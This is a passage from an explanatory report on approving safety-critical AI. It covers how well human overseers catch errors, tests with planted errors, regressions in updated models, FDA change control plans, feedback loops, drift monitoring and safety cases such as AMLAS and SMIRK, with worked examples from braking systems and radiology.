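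Mitchell and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, and it draws partly on users' own accounts and on studies of other kinds of software. The colonoscopy results suggest that skill loss is less certain than the paper implies. Its point about volume is harder to dispute, because a person cannot check every action if an agent takes more of them than the person can read.

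Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people using a language model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. Some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. In one of the researchers' own experiments, participants became more confident in a model's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

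A system can become safer even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one model errs in 1% of cases and its overseer catches 70% of the errors without ever overriding a correct output, so that errors remain in 0.3% of cases. If a better model errs in only 0.1% of cases and its bored overseer catches nothing, a third as many errors remain, and the system is safer provided that these errors are no more harmful. But if the manufacturer assumes that people will still catch 70%, it will predict an error rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. The catch rate for one model is therefore poor evidence of the catch rate for its successor, even when the successor is better.

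## How can the human role be designed and tested before approval?

A manufacturer that relies on people to correct its system's errors needs evidence from people working with the version it wants to sell. European rules have many requirements for what those people should know and be able to do, but few for showing that they catch errors.

### What the rules require

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) adds that oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. More autonomous systems therefore need stronger oversight, although they are usually harder to oversee. Equivalent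 rules for cars and aircraft are to be set in the laws specific to those sectors.

Article 14 also requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation bias in the AI Act*). A warning in the manual and an hour of training might be enough to comply. But awareness does not guarantee that people can resist the bias, and wrong suggestions have misled even physicians trained in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They want technical standards to draw on current research and to hold both the provider and the organisation using the system accountable.

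The March 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper divides AI levels 1 to 3 by how much authority the user keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the system's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Highlights nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggests a diversion route |
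| 2A | Decides or acts, while the user can check and override everything | Full | Configures the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the user in real time | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Operates alone unless an alert leads the user to step in | Limited | One person supervises a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Operates without a user | None | Fully autonomous flight |

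The invented braking system shows why the boundaries between levels matter, although EASA does not regulate cars. The driver can override any braking, which resembles level 2A. But nobody can check a decision the system makes 1.5 seconds before impact, so the driver's real authority is closer to level 3A. When in doubt, applicants have to assume the higher level.

The concept paper also lists 34 human-factors objectives, mainly for level 2. For example, if a procedure requires a second person to validate a decision, the system must request that check early enough for the user to intervene. If a system replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the new procedure should be at least as effective as the old one. EASA also expects applicants to test the system with a broad range of users and to show in trials that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. These objectives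 cover whether people can cope as well as what they know, but they set no minimum for the share of errors people must catch. EASA's existing guidance on flight decks treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict.

Rules for cars focus on the driver's attention. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has had to warn a distracted driver. Above 50 km/h, it must do so once the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 58 metres. UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. It requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. A car can pass these tests even if attentive drivers don't notice in time that it has failed to brake.

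### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold: the person has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which fatigue can weaken), and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) turns these into practical questions, such as whether overseers notice the relevant information and have time to act on it. The table applies the main conditions to the braking system.

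| Condition | Problem | Design measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The driver can't tell that glare has blinded the camera | Show a warning when image quality drops |
| Time | The system brakes only 1.5 seconds before impact | Tell drivers to brake as if the system did not exist |
| Authority | The car brakes hard for a shadow | Let the accelerator cancel the braking at once |
| Skill | The driver has never had to override the system | Let new owners practise on a test track or simulator |
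| Motivation | Years without a failure make watching seem pointless | Keep the driver steering, and monitor their gaze |

Time is the hardest condition to meet. A driver who takes two seconds to react needs about 51 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but the system normally brakes 25 metres from the pedestrian. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes will hit the pedestrian at full speed before touching the pedal. The manufacturer can therefore count the driver as a safeguard against pedestrians the system misses only when the driver sees them early and brakes without waiting.

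An override that comes too late to change the outcome may also weaken the overseer's sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The finding concerns how people felt, not how well they performed. Gaube and colleagues warn of a related injustice, in which an organisation blames the overseer for a failure the overseer could not have prevented.

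Motivation depends partly on how an employer organises the work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were about participants' experiences and needs, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

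Adding a second overseer can create a risk that each will leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to an AI system for hiring that had two overseers.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Instead of asking a person to check everything, designers can have the model handle the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest on, which researchers call deferral. For each case $x$, the model estimates its own probability of error, $\hat e(x)$, and the designers set a threshold $\tau$:

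$$\text{decide automatically if } \hat e(x) \le \tau, \quad\text{otherwise pass the case to a person}$$

If all errors are equally harmful and the person's time is unlimited, the best threshold is the person's own error rate on the same kind of case. In a hypothetical example, a model looks for bleeding in 1,000 head scans, and a radiologist is wrong about 3% of them.

| Model's estimated error rate | Scans | Expected errors if the model decides | Expected errors if the radiologist decides |
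|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 2% | 150 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 1.5 |

The model alone would make 13.8 errors and the radiologist alone would make 30. With a threshold of 3%, the radiologist reads only the 50 most doubtful scans, and the total falls to 5.3 errors. A threshold of 1% produces 6.8 errors, even though it looks more cautious, because the radiologist also reads the 150 scans in the middle row and is less accurate on them than the model.

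This gain depends on the radiologist doing as well on the doubtful scans as on ordinary ones. Scans that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If the radiologist misreads 15% of the deferred scans, the total rises to 11.3 and most of the gain disappears.

Workload can have the same effect. At four minutes per scan, 50 scans take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a new scanner produces images less like those the model was trained on and the model defers 150 scans, reading them takes ten hours. The hospital must then find more staff or accept hurried work.

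Poor confidence estimates are harder to notice. Suppose the model is wrong about 1% of the 800 scans for which it estimates a 0.1% chance of error. The total is then 12.5 errors instead of 5.3, and nobody reviews the scans that contain most of them. Distribution shift makes such underestimates more likely, because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. EASA wants confidence figures to be based on actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty, and wants the system to monitor them in use. A hospital can also have a radiologist read a random sample of the scans that the model decided alone.

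The braking system can only hand control to the driver in advance, for instance by switching itself off in fog and alerting them that it is off.

### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

EASA expects systems from level 1B upwards to explain their output well enough for users to judge whether it is appropriate. Designers have to balance detail against the effort of reading it, and in an emergency the explanation may have to come afterwards. The braking system could show "braked for pedestrian" once the car has stopped.

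Experiments give little reason to rely on explanations to help people notice an AI system's errors. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations, but explanations did not reduce the harm done by wrong advice in a personnel selection task. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

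Explanations can also do harm. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If most recommendations are correct, explanations can raise average accuracy while lowering the share of errors that people catch. A manufacturer therefore needs to report separately how people perform when the AI is wrong.

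Confidence displays have a more limited benefit. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that the displays helped people trust the AI more when it was reliable and less when it wasn't, but did not by themselves improve people's decisions. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks.

Designs that force people to think for themselves look more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users under time pressure may look for ways around them. In radiology, such a design could require radiologists to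 record an opinion before seeing the model's, though this would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose the manufacturer of the scan reader changes the design so that a radiologist reviews every output, and claims that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of the model's errors. If reviewers catch 29 errors out of 29, the zero-failure bound supports the claim with 95% confidence:

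$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewers would have to work through about 2,900 cases to see 29 errors. Testers can reduce that number by replacing some correct outputs with wrong ones.

If the test requires a perfect score, a group of reviewers whose true miss rate is only 2% will still fail it 44% of the time. If the manufacturer instead plants 46 errors and allows one miss, passing supports the same claim, and this group passes 77% of the time. The manufacturer has to choose the number of errors and the pass mark before the test starts.

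The test also has to count wrong overrides, since reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than 0.9% of correct outputs. Showing this takes about 330 correct outputs with no wrong overrides, so the shortest test that also includes the planted errors has about 360 cases.

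The choice of participants determines whom the result applies to. If one reviewer catches all 29 errors, the result applies only to that reviewer. If 29 people chosen at random from the intended users each face one error and all catch it, the bound applies to the average miss rate among those users. For drivers, only one error each makes sense, because a driver whose car has just failed to brake will watch closely for the next failure. Each could drive uneventfully in a simulator for an hour before the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If dangerous failures occurred naturally once per 1,000 hours, observing 29 of them would take 29,000 hours of driving.

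Testers should plant mistakes that the model made during development, because invented ones may be too obvious. Participants should have the same time, interruptions and training as ordinary users. Testers should also score the model's unreviewed output on the same cases, to show whether human review improves it. They should include a group working without the model, to show whether using the model makes people worse at finding errors.

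### When participants expect errors

With 29 planted errors among 360 cases, 8% of the outputs are wrong, eight times the natural rate. Participants may therefore search harder than they would at work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who showed the same effect could meet a 10% limit in the test and then miss three times as large a share of the errors in use.

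Testers can keep the planted rate at 1% by giving each of 29 reviewers 100 cases with one error among them. This again takes 2,900 cases, so planting errors no longer saves work, but the testers know in advance which outputs are wrong and can choose the kinds of error. They can also hide planted errors in several months of routine work, if the software reveals and corrects each one before it affects a patient. The reviewers would still know about the trial, but they would have more time to return to their normal habits. Testers can't safely plant braking failures on public roads. Drivers in a simulator may be more alert to a test than they would be on a real street, and also less careful because they know that nobody will get hurt.

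### Do regulators require such tests?

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the article in The Parliament Magazine proposed making randomised trials of human oversight part of conformity assessment. It also argued that a biased system should not be used if people can't correct its bias. Article 14 as adopted requires no such trial and sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, describe possible compliance checks that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and trained users, but not to find out whether those users will press the button in time.

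EASA's user trials come closer to such a test, though its concept paper is still guidance and does not prescribe planted errors. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An applicant whose safety calculation assumes that people catch 90% of errors can hardly answer that question without a test with planted errors.

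## What happens when an approved model is changed or keeps learning?

An approval covers the version the assessor examined. If the manufacturer of the braking system retrains its network, the weights change, and the old tests, proofs and driver trials may no longer apply to the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the manufacturer later makes a significant change, it generally has to apply again.

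The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI by whether the designer still controls the algorithm directly. A learned model is frozen, so only its surroundings can change, and the FAA would handle those changes through the existing safety programme for aircraft in service. A learning model can get worse after the last check, for example by learning inaccurate information or lessons that hold only in one place. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* makes the same distinction. The association, whose members want to sell this technology, accepts that learning AI needs new regulatory approaches.

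Some products can change even if their manufacturer doesn't retrain them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that many generative devices are built on another company's model. A manufacturer that wants a fixed version therefore has to make sure its supplier doesn't replace that model.

### Better on average, worse for some

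Suppose the braking system's manufacturer tests its old and new detectors on the same 10,000 pedestrians.

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detected | 9,740 | 60 |
| Old version missed | 110 | 90 |

The miss rate falls from 2% to 1.5% because the new version detects 110 people whom the old one missed, but it also misses 60 whom the old one detected. Engineers call these new misses regressions. If 22 of those 60 people use a wheelchair, and only 2 of the 110 do, the new version misses 30 of the test's 100 wheelchair users, up from 10.

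In an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, 50 image classifiers scored almost identically on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. Replacing one classifier with another that scores slightly higher on ordinary images could therefore reduce accuracy on pixelated ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that accuracy would fall by more than 3.4 points in about one replacement in six. This variation comes from chance in training alone, and new training data could cause further losses in accuracy.

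A manufacturer can find regressions by running both versions on the same cases and examining each case that only the new version gets wrong. By the zero-failure bound, it would need to test 3,000 cases that the old version got right, and find no new errors, to claim that fewer than 0.1% of such cases have regressed. It should also check groups such as wheelchair users separately. Drivers may have learned which situations the old version handled unreliably, but that experience won't prepare them for new weaknesses.

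### Changes approved in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every update is slow, so since 2022 US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a medical device. The plan lists later changes that would normally need a new application, and the manufacturer can make them without one if it follows the plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, stresses that plans are optional and that each applies only to the device version it was authorised with.

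FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The first part describes the changes. The FDA wants it to list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and to give a reason for each. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

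The second part is the protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, what will trigger retraining and how it will be done, how the manufacturer will test the new version against pass marks set in advance, and how it will release the update. Release includes telling users what has changed and monitoring the new version. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

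In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device after each individual change with the unchanged device, weighs the benefits and risks, including bias, and explains how the tests control those risks. The manufacturer also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses add up. If a device starts with a sensitivity of 95% and each update may lose up to 1 percentage point, five updates that each lose 0.9 points would reduce it to 90.5%. The same limit measured from the original device would stop the second update.

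A manufacturer that can't resolve an update's test failure must record the failure and not release the update. But it may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Assessors should look closely at such repeats, because a model can pass by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 retrained models that are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

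### One permitted change and one refused

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the figures open, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 points. The retrained model has significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 2,000 episodes of instability. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.2% to 90.8%, all of it above the 88% limit, so the manufacturer can release the update without a new application. With the same result on only 500 episodes, the interval would start at 86.8% and the update would fail. (This treats the original 90% as exactly known.)

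In the other version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but has to apply again, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The FDA also refuses a planned change if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different method to establish the correct answers.

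In another, less convincing example, the agency allows skin-lesion software to be extended to two more smartphones if the manufacturer shows that performance is statistically equivalent on average. The experiment with five phones showed that a network can be about equally accurate with each phone but wrong on different pictures. A plan should therefore also limit how many patients may get a worse answer.

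The FDA's companion guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is not final. The agency published a draft in January 2025 and gave it second-tier priority in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

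### Learning from users' corrections

Retraining needs labelled cases from actual use, and the easiest labels to get come from the people who already check the model. But these people also make mistakes. In the earlier example, an overseer checks 10,000 decisions and overrides 565 of them. If a developer trains on only those overrides, 88% of the labels are wrong. If the developer also treats every accepted output as correct, 525 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, although the model made only 100 mistakes. Random labelling mistakes may partly cancel out in training, but the model will tend to learn any that follow a pattern.

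Corrections also cover some kinds of error better than others. When the braking system stops for a shadow, the driver presses the accelerator, which leaves a clear record of a false alarm. When the system misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the log may look like ordinary driving. The records would therefore contain many examples of needless braking and few of missed people, so a network trained on them could learn to brake less often. Similarly, if a model sends a radiologist only the scans it classifies with low confidence, it gets no labels for the scans it misclassifies with high confidence.

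In a feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the data that later versions learn from. Suppose a model finds 90% of tumours, radiologists find a share $r$ of those it misses, and the hospital records the rest as healthy. The supplier retrains the model every year on these records. If each new model finds 90% of the share of tumours that the records labelled correctly, and $m_t$ is the share that the model finds after $t$ retrainings, then

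$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,\big[m_t + r(1-m_t)\big]$$

| Radiologists find, of the tumours the model misses | At the start | After 1 retraining | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 39% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| None | 90% | 81% | 66% | 0% |

The first two catch rates come from readers in the small British eye-tracking study, working without AI (71%) and with it (39%). The last row applies if nobody looks at scans that the model has cleared. Some missed tumours would be found later and the records corrected, so the loop would probably be weaker in practice.

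The hospital could easily overlook the decline because its records omit every tumour that both the model and the radiologists missed. In the middle row, after three retrainings, the model finds 80% of all tumours but 91% of the recorded ones. To measure the true detection rate, the hospital needs people who haven't seen the model's output to label a random sample of scans, preferably with patient follow-up.

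### The European rules

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A supplier that freezes each version but retrains the model every year on a hospital's records can create the same loop. For that supplier, the Act's general duties on data quality may matter more than Article 15.

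Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This arrangement resembles a PCCP, but the FDA reviews every plan before authorising it. In Europe, a manufacturer that is allowed to use module A can assess its own plan without an outside examiner.

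Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a notified body must be involved in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. One example is a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The quoted phrase clearly covers a system that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the manufacturer trained and froze before sale.

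The regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment any hazards they can foresee, when they sell the machine, from the intended evolution of its behaviour.

### How quickly does monitoring detect a rise in errors?

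A frozen model can also get worse in use, because patients, cameras and streets change. Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 randomly chosen cases a week and the model's normal error rate is 2%. A three-sigma control chart raises an alarm when the weekly rate is more than three standard deviations above normal:

$$0.02 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0333$$

The alarm therefore goes off at 34 errors or more. If the true rate rises to 3%, the expected count is 30 errors a week, which is still below the limit. The chance of reaching 34 is about 25% each week, so the alarm takes four weeks on average, and about 5% of the time it takes more than ten. If the model handles 10,000 cases a week, it makes about 400 extra errors in those four weeks. The same limit keeps false alarms to about one every eight years.

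With 250 labels a week instead of 1,000, the average delay grows to 13 weeks. A cumulative chart adds up each week's excess over a reference value, such as 25 errors, so it usually detects a small, lasting rise sooner. Thirty errors a week would never trigger the three-sigma chart, but would add 5 to the cumulative total each week.

These delays apply only if correct labels arrive at once. If a biopsy result takes eight weeks, the average time to an alarm rises from four weeks to 12. The wait can be far longer for cancers that doctors discover only between screening rounds.

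Missing labels can hide the rise in errors altogether. Suppose the hospital counts only the errors that its reviewers catch, and they catch 70%. The recorded rate then rises from 1.4% to 2.1%, and a chart adjusted to this lower baseline takes about six weeks to raise an alarm. But if the reviewers' catch rate falls to 47% at the same time, perhaps because they have come to trust the model, the recorded rate stays at 1.4% and the chart raises no alarm. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs need no labels and can react faster, but they don't show whether the model is making more mistakes.

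US requirements for this kind of monitoring vary between devices. For one type of software that estimates the risk of sepsis, the FDA requires a plan for managing performance after release. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, and that people still disagree about whether the FDA needs new legal powers.

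### Could an assessor approve a model that keeps learning?

The case for online learning is strongest where conditions differ between sites. The updated Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. A system that adjusted itself within approved limits could suit each hospital and follow changes in its patients, so the hospital wouldn't have to wait months for a new version. The FDA is willing to consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them.

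Such boundaries are convincing if only a few numbers can change. Suppose the braking network stays frozen, but the car may move the braking threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold can only increase the share of pedestrians the detector misses and reduce the share of false detections. An assessor can therefore cover the whole range in one assessment by measuring misses at 0.6 and false detections at 0.4, where each is highest. A change in the kinds of street on which the car drives would still invalidate these figures.

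No such ordering exists for millions of weights. A small change to many of them might improve detection in rain but ruin detection of people in wheelchairs, so limiting how far each weight may move does not limit the harm. The car could test every new version on stored images before using it, but those images would not include new hazards, and the model would gradually become fitted to them through repeated use. A run-time monitor can contain some bad outputs, but only for hazards that the monitor itself can detect.

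Online learning also makes it harder to combine evidence from a fleet. If 1,000 cars with the same frozen network each drive 300 hours without a failure, the manufacturer has 300,000 hours of evidence and can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. If every car has learned something different, the manufacturer has only 300 hours of evidence for each version and can claim only a rate below 1 in 100 per hour. Investigators would also need a record of the exact weights the car was using when it crashed.

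KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, raised a more basic objection to approving the learning process instead of each result. In *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021), it argued that process criteria could replace checks of the product only once someone had shown that they were complete and reliable. Nobody has shown this for online learning in safety-critical products. Approval within fixed bounds is therefore reasonable for a threshold or a few settings whose whole range an assessor can test, but not yet for a network that updates its own weights. A manufacturer can still get much of the benefit of online learning by collecting data in use, retraining offline and testing each new version before release.

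## How is the evidence joined into a case for approval?

By the end of development, the manufacturer of the braking system has hazard analyses, data records, test results, a few proofs and perhaps a driver trial. None of these alone shows that the car is safe enough to sell. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

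*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of people in the car's path". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a log of 3,000 successful detections supports the claim only if the test streets resemble the streets where customers will drive.

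### One branch for the braking system

One hazard is that the car does not brake for a person in its path. The team derives from this hazard the safety requirement that a car travelling at 60 km/h must stop before it reaches a person standing still 30 metres ahead. The earlier stopping-distance calculation shows that the car can do this if the detector reports the person within half a second. The model must therefore report such a person within 15 images, and the team decides that it must do so in at least 99.9% of encounters.

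The team then tests 3,000 independent encounters, and the detector succeeds in all of them. The team can use the zero-failure bound to claim with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. To complete the argument, the team has to show that the brakes deliver the assumed force and that the test encounters are typical of ordinary use.

If only 40 of the 3,000 people used a wheelchair, detecting all 40 would rule out only miss rates above about 7%. The evidence would then support the claim for pedestrians on average but not for wheelchair users. The team could test more wheelchair users, or state the remaining doubt in the safety case and let the assessor decide whether to accept it.

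### The six stages of AMLAS

A complete safety case has many such branches, and developers of trained components used to invent the structure each time. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which divides the work into six stages and provides an argument template for each.

| Stage | What the developers have to justify | Example from the braking system |
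|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the trained component | Report a person 30 metres ahead within half a second |
| Safety requirements | That the model's performance and robustness requirements are sufficient | Succeed in 99.9% of encounters, including in light rain |
| Data | That the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include enough wheelchair users |
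| Learning | That the type of model and the training method suit the requirements | Choose a network that can process 30 images a second |
| Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data not used in development | Test 3,000 new encounters |
| Deployment | That the model still meets them inside the finished system | Repeat the tests on the car's own processor |

The stages of AMLAS resemble those of learning assurance in aviation, but its argument templates also require the team to justify its choices. For example, as well as recording that it collected 100 images for each combination of conditions, the team has to explain why 100 are enough. AMLAS covers only the trained component and assumes that someone has already analysed the hazards of the whole system.

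### SMIRK, a public example from 2023

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, and the fullest public example of AMLAS comes from a research project. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg et al., 2023) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The researchers released both its software and its safety case. The project is still a useful example of how to build a safety case, but its object detector, YOLOv5, dates from 2020, so it doesn't show how well current detectors perform.

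The researchers kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straight, flat country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A simulated radar detects objects the car would hit within four seconds, a distance of 78 metres at top speed. The network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The researchers trained the network on images from the same simulator.

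The network had to detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, it also had to miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The second requirement is much stricter. A network that missed 7% of images at random would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences, four times the limit. To pass, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. Real misses tend to come in runs, because successive images are similar, so a team has to test whole sequences instead of calculating the result from single images.

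SMIRK's input monitor rejects images unlike the training data, and the car then does not brake. The monitor prevents some braking for objects that are not people, but it adds a missed detection if it rejects an image of a real pedestrian. Not braking is a defensible default when a driver remains responsible for the car, but it would be dangerous in a driverless car.

Borg and colleagues tested the network on its own and as part of the complete system in the simulator, and concluded that the trained component was safe within its domain. They described that domain as "minimalistic" and SMIRK as a demonstrator. The safety case contains no evidence about real cameras, bends, crowds or darkness. Because the training and test images came from one simulator, the results don't show how well the network would work on images from another source. According to guidance from the University of York, simulations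 are less suited to showing resilience against unknown triggers of failure, so some tests with vehicles will always be necessary.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

For aircraft, the FAA and NASA are considering a shorter set of top-level claims, called the Overarching Properties, as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't handle. There are three:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do.
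- Correctness: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

A braking system would fail on intent if its requirements didn't cover people who are away from crosswalks. It might fail on innocuity if it met its requirements but had also learned to rely on zebra stripes.

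Paul and colleagues applied the properties to their hypothetical runway-alignment system, which they placed at level A, the strictest. Their July 2026 report for the FAA is research, not agency policy. One failure they identified is that slight noise or tilt in an image makes the network give a wrong steering correction. To prevent this, they require the training data to include all known, non-malicious variations that can affect the output. The requirement does not cover variations that nobody has identified yet, and the researchers left its quality outside the scope of their study.

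Their top-level example requirement has a more basic problem. It requires the system to compute the aircraft's angle to the runway's centre line but sets no maximum error. In the study's data, a network trained only on afternoon images had a mean squared error 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon. Training on all conditions narrowed this difference, but without a limit an assessor can't say whether the result is good enough.

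Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify the part of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a safeguard against each, either in the network's own requirements or in the flight computer that uses its output. If the list is complete, no harmful side effect remains, but they concede that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system. They also give no evidence for the premises of their arguments and do not settle how to estimate a network's probability of failure. The study therefore gives applicants a structure for a level A argument but does not show that anyone could complete one.

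### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases became central to international car regulation on 24 June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. These rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task while active, so they would not cover the invented braking system. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a parallel Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

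According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. They must test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report how they perform after sale. The vehicles also have to record safety-relevant data. The law firm Sidley's summary of the draft rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case their "center of gravity". In the safety case, the manufacturer has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

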